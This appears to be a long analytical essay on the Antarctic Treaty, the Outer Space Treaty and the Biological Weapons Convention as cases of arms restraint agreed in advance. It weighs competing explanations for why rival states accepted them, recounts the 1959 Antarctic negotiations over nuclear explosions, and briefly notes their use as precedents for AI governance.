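# Arms restraint agreed before any catastrophe: Antarctica, outer space and biological weapons, and what they imply for AI

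## The three agreements and what they forbid

Between 1959 and 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other states agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica (the Antarctic Treaty, 1959), to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit (the Outer Space Treaty, 1967) and to give up biological weapons altogether (the Biological Weapons Convention, 1972). All three treaties remain in force. Most arms control deals with weapons that armies already hold in quantity and have often used. States agreed to these three treaties before that point, so people cite them when asking whether governments can limit a dangerous technology in advance.

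### Giving up a weapon, a place or a use

The three agreements date from the Cold War, the decades of rivalry after 1945 between an American-led and a Soviet-led bloc. Both sides were building nuclear weapons as fast as they could, and in 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn, 2025) describes such rivals as caught in a security dilemma. No world police protects a state, so it arms itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence, so it arms too. The book defines arms control as any cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent, or cheaper to prepare for.

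An arms restraint agreement can ban a weapon entirely, ban it from a particular place, or ban only its use. Under the first kind, a state may not have the weapon anywhere. Under the second, it can keep the weapon everywhere else, so the sacrifice may be small. Under the third, it can still make and store the weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was of the third kind, since it prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

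Demilitarizing a place bans all military activity there, while denuclearizing it bans nuclear weapons but may leave soldiers, bases and conventional arms legal. The difference matters for outer space, where people often assume that the treaty banned more than it did.

Specialists classify all these agreements as preventive arms control. In *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, the physicist Altmann (2017) divides a weapon's life into research, development, testing, acquisition and use, and defines preventive arms control as a limit that takes effect before acquisition. Altmann lists the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, although a strict reading of this definition would exclude it because some states had already acquired the weapons. The term fits these agreements better if defined slightly more loosely, as an agreement to limit a weapon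 before states deploy it or use it on a large scale.

Every such agreement raises the problem of verification, or how the parties check that the others are keeping their word. Altmann argues that without reliable checks each side suspects the other of cheating, and that this suspicion is itself a motive to cheat. But checks also expose military secrets, so armed forces resist them. The least intrusive checks use a state's own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. These work well for large objects. American Corona satellites photographed the same spot at Yurya in Russia in mid-1961 and mid-1962, and the second picture revealed a missile site under construction. Smaller objects call for on-site inspection, in which one side's people visit the other side's facilities. Moscow was reluctant to allow this throughout the period.

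### The Antarctic Treaty

Twelve states signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations text) in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force on 23 June 1961. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and the seven countries that claimed parts of the continent: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The other signatories were Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The treaty covers everything south of latitude 60° south, including ice shelves, but it does not change states' rights on the high seas, so navies can still sail there.

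Article I reserves Antarctica for "peaceful purposes only" and bans military bases, fortifications, maneuvers and the testing of any type of weapon. It allows soldiers and military equipment to support science, but each state has to announce in advance any that it means to bring in, which makes the exception harder to abuse.

Article V adds a ban on dumping radioactive waste and on all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones for digging, mining or science. It does not mention stored warheads, which fall under Article I as a measure of a military nature. Under Article V's second paragraph, if all the states with decision rights under the treaty later join a wider international agreement on nuclear energy, including explosions, that agreement's rules will also apply in Antarctica.

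Article IV leaves the territorial disputes unresolved. No state gives up its claim or has to recognise another's. While the treaty lasts, no state may make a new claim, and nothing a state does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim, so keeping a garrison there can no longer gain it legal title. The Federation of American Scientists' online history, *Antarctic Treaty*, shows why this was needed: the Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlapped, and Washington and Moscow recognised no claims while reserving the right to make their own.

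The inspection rules in Article VII were remarkable for 1959. States with decision rights may name observers, who can go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. Observers may inspect stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft at loading and unloading points, and may observe any area from the air. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, call the Soviet acceptance of these rules a significant breakthrough and trace later inspection regimes back to it.

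States have used their right to inspect. According to FAS, the United States carried out seven inspections between 1971 and 1989, all of which included Soviet facilities. A team that visited eight sites in 1995 saw no armaments and no banned nuclear activity. In 2020 an American team inspected a Chinese station under construction at Inexpressible Island, which its leader describes in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. But Press and McGee report that distance, weather and cost leave many facilities rarely inspected and some never inspected, and that inspectors usually give notice for safety. Critics add that inspectors may miss dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses.

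The treaty now has 58 parties, 29 of which make decisions by consensus, so any one of the 29 can block the rest. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, describes how they failed in May 2026 to agree on admitting Belarus, Canada or Türkiye to this group, with the war in Ukraine in the background. The dispute was about who may vote and did not affect the ban on arms, but Ferrada sees it as a sign that Antarctic politics is less sheltered from the rest of the world than its diplomats like to suggest.

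### The Outer Space Treaty

*The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967 and came into force on 10 October that year, according to the United Nations' text. It built on the UN General Assembly's unanimous call in October 1963 for states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. That call was a declaratory ban, a public statement of restraint with no binding treaty or inspections behind it. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space counted 116 parties to the treaty at the start of 2025 in *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). Latvia and Malaysia have joined since, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, bringing the total to 118.

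The first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from placing nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. The second restricts military activity more broadly, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where it bans military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers in nearly the same words as the Antarctic Treaty. Neither paragraph bans conventional weapons in orbit.

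The treaty still allows many military uses of space. Pobjie, in *Outer Space, Military Uses of*, an encyclopedia entry on the law, notes that states may put conventional weapons in orbit and, under this treaty, may test and use them there. Military satellites are also legal. The drafting history indicates that the negotiators deliberately left the empty space between celestial bodies out of the second paragraph. Even on the Moon, lawyers dispute whether "peaceful" means non-military or just non-aggressive, and most spacefaring states prefer the second reading. China, the United States, India and Russia have all destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests since 2007. The United States protested that the Chinese test went against the spirit of the treaty, but no article forbids such a test outright.

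Missiles are the other large gap. An intercontinental missile travels through space on its way to a target, but the treaty does not stop states from launching one, even with a nuclear warhead (Arms Control Association, *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, 2024). Article IV does prohibit orbital bombardment, which means keeping warheads on satellites and bringing them down on command. The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS, fell between the two. According to The Space Review, it was designed to put a warhead into a low orbit over the poles, then fire retrorockets to drop it on the United States from a direction that American radar did not cover, before it had completed one circuit of the Earth. On a common reading of the law, an object must complete a circuit to count as "placed in orbit", so the ban did not cover FOBS.

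This treaty allows only limited inspection. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits by other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Nothing similar applies to satellites, in orbit or on the launch pad. FAS's *Outer Space Treaty* records that the United States had accepted the 1963 resolution without any checks because it judged its own tracking systems good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit. It is harder to tell whether an object in orbit carries a warhead.

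### The Biological Weapons Convention

A biological weapon consists of a microorganism or virus and the means of delivering it to cause disease in people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention also covers toxins, which are nonliving poisons made by organisms, such as botulinum toxin. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counts 189 parties and four states that have signed but not ratified it, and describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

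Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, states undertake never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The list omits use because the 1925 Geneva Protocol already covered it, and because a state cannot use a weapon without possessing it. Whether a laboratory may keep dangerous germs depends on the purpose. It may hold types and quantities justified by vaccines, protection or other peaceful work, but the same germs are illegal without that justification. Almost everything in the field is dual-use, so it is hard to see where else the drafters could have drawn the line. But a rule based on purpose makes violations difficult to recognise from outside, and sometimes from inside.

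Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention goes further than the other two treaties by requiring states to destroy any biological weapons they already had, or turn them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the convention taking effect. Other articles forbid states from helping anyone else acquire these weapons and require each state to outlaw them at home.

The convention provides very little enforcement. States promise to consult one another when a problem arises, and under Article VI a state that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council and ask it to investigate. The Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto there, so neither had much to fear from a complaint. The convention has no inspectors or routine checks, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001.

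| | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | All military activity, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and radioactive waste south of 60° south | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit or elsewhere in space; bases, weapons tests and maneuvers on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Developing, making, storing or keeping biological and toxin weapons anywhere |
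| Did the weapon exist? | Nuclear weapons did, but none stood in Antarctica | Warheads, rockets and satellites did, but no state is known to have put a warhead in orbit | Yes, and some states had built up stocks |
| Who could have built it? | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons; any signatory could have set up a military base | In practice the United States and the Soviet Union | Many states with trained microbiologists and some industry |
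| How do parties check compliance? | On-site inspection at any time, flights overhead, advance notice of expeditions | Visits on the Moon and other celestial bodies; for orbit, only each state's own tracking | Consultation, and complaint to the Security Council |

The agreements also differ in how a state can leave them. A state can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's written notice, and the Biological Weapons Convention if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A state can leave the Antarctic Treaty only through a failed or unratified amendment.

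### What "before any catastrophe" means

The phrase "before any catastrophe" can be true only in a narrow sense, because nuclear weapons had destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945 and Japan's army had spread disease in China during the same war. The narrow claim is that, when states agreed to each ban, the weapon had not yet caused mass harm in the form that the ban covers. Nobody had set off a nuclear weapon in Antarctica or dropped one from orbit. The claim is shakier for biological weapons, since it depends on how much harm counts as mass harm. The premise is open to dispute and has to be tested against the record before anyone relies on it.

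People are already building on such precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to its commentary, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a threat that already exists, while the draft aims to stop one from ever existing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the Biological Weapons Convention among the treaties that researchers draw on when they propose limits on military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the convention's verification problems to those that AI agreements would face. The treaty texts cannot settle whether any of these comparisons holds, because that depends on what let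 rival states agree to these bans and whether it could happen again with AI.

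## Three explanations of why states gave these weapons up

Scholars give three main explanations for why rival states agreed to these bans. The first is that governments gave up only what they did not want. The second is that governments exchanged the weapon for something they valued more. The third is that people saw a danger coming, and that scientists, protesters, lawyers and smaller states pushed governments to act on it. A government can have several motives at once, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) criticises writers who insist on a single logic and play down the rest. But the three explanations predict different things about what officials wrote in private, which options they turned down and whether states later kept their word, so historians can at least partly tell them apart using the historical record.

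### States gave up only what they did not want

In *The Heavens and the Earth*, the historian Walter McDougall used archives in the United States and Europe to compare the American, European and Soviet space programs, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's page on the book. McDougall credited the Outer Space Treaty with opening space to developing countries. But he called it "all show and no substance" as a barrier to weapons, Buono reports in *The Province of All Mankind* (2025). He mocked diplomats for celebrating as though the treaty had stopped astronauts and cosmonauts from fighting a colonial war on the Moon.

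Throughout the Cold War, launching a nuclear warhead from the Earth's surface was cheaper and more efficient than launching one from orbit, so a government that promised to keep warheads out of orbit lost very little. Some newspapers said so at the time, and the *Chicago Tribune* saw "nothing to gain" from a military installation on the Moon. Buono adds that many scholars believe the superpowers would never have signed if the technology to arm space had been ready.

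The late strategist Colin Gray turned this kind of doubt into a general theory, which he called the arms control paradox and set out in *House of Cards* (1992). States arm because they have political quarrels. The more likely they think a war is, the more they value the weapons they would fight it with, and the less willing they are to limit them. When the quarrel dies down they agree to limits easily, but by then they have little reason to use the weapons anyway. Bauer, who writes on conventional arms control, gives the short version: "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Gray also had a joke about it, which Keith Payne repeats in the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026): "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" (Amy Nelson has since used the phrase "arms control paradox" for a different problem, that uncertainty makes agreements both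 more urgent and harder to reach, according to the bookseller Woodslane.)

In a 1982 essay included in the posthumous collection *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Gray argued that American negotiators had wrongly come to see the arms race as a system they could regulate with very little reference to politics. He thought geopolitical and ideological hostility drove it. He also thought Soviet programs followed five-year plans and their own inertia, so they responded much more to the general level of American spending than to any single American weapon. If that is right, cancelling one weapon will not persuade a rival to cancel its own. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Russia and China, whose military buildups he sees as the means to a world order that Washington opposes.

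Gray's theory is hard to test. If every signed agreement counts as proof that the weapon was unimportant, no agreement can count against the theory. Testing it requires a separate measure of how much states wanted the weapon before they signed, such as what the armed forces asked for and what governments spent. The theory also explains little about rivals who are hostile but afraid of war. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose work shaped American thinking about arms control, had that case in mind. Daase and Kuhn's definition of arms control echoes theirs, which an H-Diplo/ISSF (2022) roundtable quotes, and enemies can share all the aims it lists. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Outer Space Treaty while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam, so the treaty looks more like Schelling and Halperin's case than a sign that hostility had ended.

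The writer Ed Regis holds a view of biological weapons similar to McDougall's. In his history of the American program, reviewed by Tucker (2000) in *Biological warfare*, Regis argues that germs are "exceedingly poor weapons". They work slowly and out of sight, so they cannot shock an enemy into surrender. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who worked to end the program, gives this some support in *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Statecraft. He recalls that the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want its weapons. For most germs nobody knew what dose would infect a person, so commanders could not work out how many aircraft to send.

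Everett Dolman, a political scientist, is often grouped with McDougall as a sceptic about the space treaty. Both think it had little to do with peace, but Dolman thinks there was a great deal in space worth having. He calls the treaty a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that bought the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. According to McKenna's *In Search of Global Security* (2021), Dolman believes that whoever controls low Earth orbit could dominate commerce in space and eventually politics on Earth, and he wants the United States to leave the treaties that restrain it and put weapons in orbit. In his account, each superpower signed because it feared the other would gain an advantage, and the cooperation was a facade.

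If states gave up only what they did not want, documents from before the negotiations should show armed forces that were indifferent to the weapon, or analysts who had already judged it inferior. Officials should not have had to cancel any serious plan to build it. Where states valued something closely related, they should have written an exception for it. They should keep the agreement while the weapon stays useless, then abandon or evade it once the technology improves.

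### States traded the weapon for something they valued more

A government may also give up a weapon it would like to have if it gets something better in return. Each of the three agreements may have involved such a trade. The Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims, so claimants could let in their rivals' scientists and inspectors without weakening those claims. The principle that no state owns outer space gave legal cover to spy satellites, which constantly pass over other countries. A state that gave up biological weapons could keep its chemical ones.

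Reconnaissance satellites mattered a great deal to Washington. When senators examined the space treaty in 1967, they asked whether it would rule out observation from space or give Moscow access to American reconnaissance satellites, and officials told them it would do neither. Buono writes that General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that American military efforts in space would double, partly because the country would need more satellites to watch for violations.

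It is less clear that Washington needed a treaty for this. Loftus Becker, the State Department's counsel, had pointed out that no country objected when Sputnik and later satellites passed overhead, so a right of passage was already forming by custom. But the superpowers spent part of the next decade arguing over whether spying from orbit was legitimate, and a binding treaty gave a firmer right than one based on other countries' failure to object.

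Another possible gain was insurance. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose views McKenna compares with Dolman's, thinks the superpowers gave up claims to the Moon because neither knew in 1967 which of them would land first. Each gave up its own chance of owning territory there to remove the risk that the other would. Such a deal is possible only while the outcome is uncertain, since a side sure of winning has no reason to insure itself.

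President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, when the United States was being criticised for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Tucker suggests that Nixon may have hoped for less criticism at home in return, while staying free to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon considered more important. Tucker calls this a likely factor but cites no document in which anyone gives it as the reason.

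Even Gray accepts that an arms treaty can benefit a state that signs it. He argues that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, served Soviet purposes because it closed off a competition in advanced technology. He does not count this in favour of arms control, since he thinks the wrong side benefited.

The first Soviet and American drafts of the Outer Space Treaty both contained a ban on nuclear weapons, as Buono records, and the negotiators bargained over other details. In 1966 the Soviet delegation demanded that any country hosting a satellite-tracking station for one party offer the same access to all, and the Americans demanded full access at all times to bases on the Moon. The Soviets dropped their demand, and the Americans settled for the more limited visits that Article XII allows. The bargaining therefore shows what each side would concede for tracking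 stations and inspections, but very little about what either would have wanted in return for giving up nuclear weapons in orbit.

If the trade explanation is correct, we should find documents in which officials weighed the weapon against what they hoped to get for it. They should have refused any version of the agreement that left that out, and fought hardest against proposals that threatened it. Such a bargain should last while both sides value what they received, and each has a reason to monitor the other. A trade with domestic critics does not depend on the rival. Nixon could keep his chemical weapons whether or not the Soviet Union gave up its biological weapons.

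### Foresight and outside pressure did real work

Buono thinks the space treaty's admirers and detractors each give an incomplete account of it. He traces the treaty to ideas about space that were circulating in Europe and the United States well before Sputnik. After 1957, one group of lawyers argued for "negative" space law, meaning that governments should decide in advance what to forbid in space. They were thinking of the atomic bomb, which governments had failed to put under international control in the 1940s. Many people concluded from that failure that laws made after a technology arrives cannot control it.

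Other lawyers disagreed, so early rules were a choice. Chester Ward, the US Navy's judge advocate general, wrote seven months before Sputnik that legislators could not draft a highway code without knowing how cars and trucks perform. Becker thought that hurrying would invite conflict, and NASA's counsel also advised against settling the law so soon. The advocates of early rules eventually got a treaty, although their grandest schemes failed, including the "Magna Carta of Space", a 1961 draft by the New York lawyer William Hyman that would have banned war in space for ever. Events also helped the advocates. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned that a treaty on the Moon would be needed within a few years. A Soviet spacecraft landed there within six weeks, and President Johnson proposed the treaty in May 1966.

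Poorer countries also pushed for changes to the treaty, but they seem to have done more for its language about sharing than for its limits on arms. Brazil wanted the promise that exploration would benefit all countries to be in Article I, where it would be binding, rather than in the preamble, and the final text put it in Article I. India's delegation thought it "disastrous" that the American draft did not extend the ban to conventional weapons, and the final text did not extend it either.

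Buono also shows that some people wanted the weapons. Air Force leaders hoped to control space, and in 1959 an Air Force study examined the effects of exploding a nuclear bomb on the Moon, an idea that found no support in the Eisenhower administration. He attributes the failure of the Pentagon's most ambitious plans to technical limits and tight budgets as well as popular opinion, and the restraint on orbital weapons to military calculation as well as moral appeals. So although Buono makes the fullest case for ideas, he does not claim that ideas alone were enough.

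According to Buono, the historian Hal Brands sees the treaty as part of the Johnson administration's successful campaign against the arms race, and thinks its ratification helped create the atmosphere for bigger agreements on nuclear proliferation and missiles. If Brands is right, even a treaty that required its signatories to give up little could have done some good.

Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, argues that pressure from the anti-nuclear movement influenced the Antarctic Treaty's ban on nuclear tests. Washington at first opposed the ban because it hoped to keep the right to test in Antarctica. Moore suggests that US policy was less enlightened than people often claim. On this account, the foresight came from outside the government.

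Meselson is the best example of a scientist who saw a danger early. In 1963, as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, he visited Fort Detrick and asked a colonel why it made anthrax. The colonel replied that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that its low cost was the best reason to stop making it. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so any invention that gave every country that kind of power would hurt it. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asks in the Statecraft interview. After Nixon's election he put the case to his friend Henry Kissinger, the new national security adviser.

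Meselson was 94 when he told this story, and some of the details are wrong. He has Ronald Reagan proposing an anti-missile treaty while William Fulbright chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but Fulbright left that post years before Reagan became president. Meselson's argument is more important than the anecdotes because it bases the case for foresight entirely on national advantage. Tucker also finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". He adds a moral explanation for why states have been so reluctant to use biological weapons, which is that people have a very old and perhaps innate horror of poison and disease.

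If foresight and pressure led states to give these weapons up, the records should show officials changing their minds after a memo, a protest or a foreign objection, and giving future dangers as their reason. They should also show civilians stopping projects that the armed forces wanted. The agreement should hold even when the weapon becomes useful, because breaking it would be politically damaging. Wheeler told the senators that world opinion would tend to restrain a state considering violating the space treaty. Meselson heard a similar argument from a Soviet negotiator. When a committee is about to approve a secret weapons program, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if the other side finds out.

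### Where the explanations disagree

Government papers will not fully explain why states gave these weapons up. A historian cleared to read classified files, writing on a National Archives page, found that it was not immediately obvious, even in American records, that arms control was subordinate to national security policy. Officials also tend to give whatever reason will persuade their reader. Dates help, since a finding that a weapon is useless is stronger evidence of motive if analysts reached it before anyone proposed a ban.

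One dispute is over how much these weapons were worth, and to whom. An air force may want a weapon that a president considers a waste of money. The value of biological weapons is the hardest to judge. Tucker describes an arsenal of filled bomblets and spray tanks in refrigerated bunkers, and sea trials in 1964 in which a 32-mile-long cloud of bacteria stayed infectious for more than 60 miles. That is difficult to reconcile with Meselson's memory of a laboratory that could not find a buyer.

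Scholars also disagree about what states gained in return, and whether they signed because of it. Almost any treaty brings its signatories some benefit. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick space treaty to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite Vietnam, and no senator wanted to vote against keeping nuclear weapons out of space. Such a gain counts as the reason a government signed only if the government would have refused to sign without it.

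The governments that called for a ban on orbiting weapons in 1963 already had some experience of what nuclear explosions do in space. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime, and the radiation endangered satellites, Buono writes. A test explosion differs from a bomb waiting in orbit, but the more this experience influenced those governments, the weaker the case is as evidence about dangers that nobody has yet seen.

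The last dispute is over whether states keep promises that nobody can check properly. Dodge expects hostile governments to ignore any limit that becomes inconvenient, and in 1967 Senator Strom Thurmond said the space treaty would be no more than a scrap of paper to the Soviet Union. Yet no state has broken that treaty's article on nuclear weapons, according to Buono. The Soviet Union did break the Biological Weapons Convention, and Regis concludes that Nixon had been naive. Tucker replies that many more states would probably have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them. On that view, the number of countries that never started a weapons program is a better measure of whether restraint worked than one country's cheating.

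Even the good record in space has more than one possible explanation. Compliance with the treaty could be partly checked, since Cyrus Vance, a senior US official, assured senators that Moscow could hide only a small number of warheads in orbit, too few to be a significant threat. The treaty may also have had little to do with the Soviet Union's decision to stop testing its fractional orbital system in 1971. A Russian military report from 1991 suggested that the program slowed because the United States had no effective missile defence.

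## Antarctica, 1959: a nuclear ban that Washington first resisted

Seven of the governments that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty wanted territory on the continent, American military chiefs wanted the option of claiming some too, and the American delegation wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions there for science. The treaty is the easiest of the three agreements to dismiss because there were no nuclear weapons in Antarctica to remove, but we can learn more about motives from what happened to each of these aims than from the absence of missiles.

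### Seven claims and a Soviet arrival

The overlapping Argentine, Chilean and British claims had already led to shooting. In 1952 Argentine soldiers at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British team unloading supplies. The next year Britain dismantled Argentine and Chilean installations on Deception Island. Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, shows that the United States nearly joined the contest. From 1924 it officially held that discovering polar land gave no title without settlement. From 1934 it also reserved rights of its own, without saying what they were, and for two decades it quietly authorised acts that could support a future claim. Early in 1958 officials were still under standing directives to claim the unclaimed areas and to consider an international regime that would include the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum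 of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958).

The Soviet Union came to Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month research program in 1957 and 1958 in which 67 countries took part. Countries with territorial claims there set their disputes aside while the program lasted. Soviet expeditions built several stations, some of them on land that Australia claimed. A 1957 American policy paper, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*, found evidence that the Soviets meant to stay after the program ended.

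The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to assert every claim the United States might have in Antarctica, and they did not want the Soviet Union to help run the continent. The State Department replied that American claims would anger allies with overlapping claims, and that excluding the Russians from a conference would not make them leave Antarctica. Claiming territory and then calling a conference was a serious enough option that the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* considered how Moscow would respond to it. President Eisenhower sided with the State Department in 1958 and invited eleven other governments to negotiate. General Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's former national security adviser, said the Pentagon went along only because it expected a great propaganda gain.

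The United States also led the negotiations partly because it feared that Moscow might soon deploy nuclear weapons on the continent, the historian Ryan Musto writes in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019). In October 1959 the *New York Times* warned that Soviet launching pads there could "blackmail the entire Southern Hemisphere". The American delegate Herman Phleger later recalled that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles would have covered southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand.

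Such bases were probably not practical. Beck notes in *Fifty years on* that military experts might have called such talk ignorant, because missiles then had limited range and anything was difficult to operate in Antarctic conditions. He thinks governments were less interested in arming the continent than in denying it to the other side, which he calls its "negative strategic utility". If he is right, each superpower gave up a base it did not much want in return for a promise that its rival would not build one.

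### How Article IV froze the claims

The United States had already proposed a shared arrangement in 1948, but all the claimants except Britain and New Zealand rejected it immediately. Muntean gives two reasons why they accepted one ten years later. The Geophysical Year had shown that rivals could work side by side on disputed ground, and Washington had adopted an idea from Julio Escudero, a Chilean, under which the claimants would keep their claims but not enforce them.

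Article IV turns this idea into law in two paragraphs. The first leaves the dispute unresolved by preserving existing claims and any basis for a claim, such as past exploration, so it protects the United States and the Soviet Union as well as the seven claimants. The second removes the reason to act on the dispute by barring new claims and freezing every state's legal position while the treaty is in force.

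The Soviet Union had stations on land that Australia regarded as its own. Without the treaty, Australia had to worry that years of Soviet occupation would one day support a Soviet title, and that its own silence would look like consent. Article IV ended both worries without requiring Australia to evict anyone. The Soviet Union could keep its stations and be sure that the United States would not annex the large unclaimed sector. Washington no longer had to choose between offending its allies with a claim and waiting to see whether Moscow claimed something first.

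Argentina and Chile remained nervous and wanted an agreement lasting only ten years, according to Musto's short Americas Quarterly article, *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions*. The final text has no end date. It allows any state with decision rights to call for a review conference after thirty years, and many people have mistaken this for an expiry date. Beck often encountered the belief that the treaty would end in 1991. Musto writes that it will be up for renewal in 2048, but Muntean's account of the law contradicts this.

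So governments did give up something they wanted in Antarctica, the power to enforce claims or to make new ones. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought the parties had gained little from the treaty. In a passage that Beck quotes, he says the treaty was worthwhile because of what each party stood to lose without it.

### The dispute over peaceful explosions

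The conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959, after 60 confidential preparatory meetings. The delegations agreed from the start that Article I would ban nuclear weapons tests, so Moore's argument that Washington opposed a ban because it hoped to keep the right to test fits 1956 better. When India suggested banning nuclear tests in Antarctica that year, American officials would say only that they had no current plans for tests there. India dropped its proposal under pressure from the claimants. By 1959 the dispute was about peaceful nuclear explosions.

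The US Atomic Energy Commission had set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. On 19 October 1959, Argentina surprised the conference by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions in Antarctica, whatever their purpose. It cited the danger of fallout, which people in many countries were already protesting.

Phleger, a San Francisco lawyer who led the American delegation and chaired the conference, opposed the idea. He said the treaty was supposed to guarantee freedom of research, and that such a technical question belonged in the nuclear test ban talks then under way in Geneva. Britain, France and, at this stage, the Soviet Union took the same view. Argentina withdrew its proposal the next day.

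The other southern governments kept pressing the issue. Australia said the wind would carry fallout from Antarctica straight over its population, although it was allowing Britain to test nuclear weapons on Australian soil. On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise that would let a state set off a peaceful explosion after notifying and consulting the others. This suited Washington because the others could object to an explosion but not prevent it.

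Moscow rejected the compromise. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* records the debate of 3 November, when the Soviet delegation asked to end the proposed sentence at the word "Antarctica", which would have removed the part about consultation and left a total ban. The Soviet delegates argued that the longer version would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. This was a fair point, since nobody could reliably tell a peaceful device from a weapon. But they also said they could accept a treaty with no article on the subject. Argentina preferred a total ban but would accept consultation. New Zealand ranked four options, with a total ban first, explosions by unanimous consent second, and the Argentine and Australian compromise third.

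Argentine politics then ended the compromise. President Arturo Frondizi had told an American diplomat on 5 November that consultation would satisfy him, but his foreign ministry disagreed, and his opponents could use the issue in local elections the following March. On 10 November the Argentine Congress resolved that no nuclear explosions should take place in Antarctica, and the next day the country's delegation called for a permanent ban. American officials suspected that diplomats close to the opposition were stirring up the issue to damage Frondizi, but the pressure worked whether or not they were right. A science adviser in the American delegation warned that the United States might soon appear to be fighting for the right to explode nuclear devices in Antarctica.

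On 11 November Moscow offered to permit nuclear explosions if every party with decision rights consented. Phleger was angry because this gave the Soviet Union a veto, but the State Department authorised him to accept. On 17 November the Soviet delegation proposed a total ban that would give way to any later international agreement on nuclear energy that all those parties had joined. The proposal stunned the other delegates; the Soviet delegation had earlier dismissed a similar Australian idea. Phleger accepted a ban on these terms on 24 November, saying he did so only to obtain a treaty. The Soviet delegates then hesitated over the clause about later agreements, but gave in after finding that all eleven other delegations opposed them. The conference settled Article V on 28 November.

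The N.Z. Press Association's *Full Agreement on Antarctic*, printed on 2 December, reported that the Soviet Union held out for a total ban, that Japan took the lead on a compromise, and that observers called the result a Soviet victory. It mentioned Argentina only in its list of signatories. Musto, by contrast, says that Argentina did more than any other delegation to secure the ban, and that the United States capitulated.

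The newspaper seems to have been describing the last week, when Japan and three other countries were looking for a formula that would still allow explosions by unanimous consent, and Moscow refused. That week's outcome did look like a Soviet win, although Moscow had also had to accept the clause on later agreements. Musto's account fits the whole six weeks better, because Argentina insisted on having an article and Moscow would have been content with none. But the total ban also needed the Soviet Union, because Argentina was ready to settle for consultation until Moscow turned it down.

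Washington gave up little by accepting the ban. The Americans had spent several weeks defending an option that no agency intended to use. During the dispute, State Department officials realised that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in explosions in Antarctica. Project Plowshare never developed plans for the continent, and peaceful nuclear explosions never became clean or cheap enough to be worth using.

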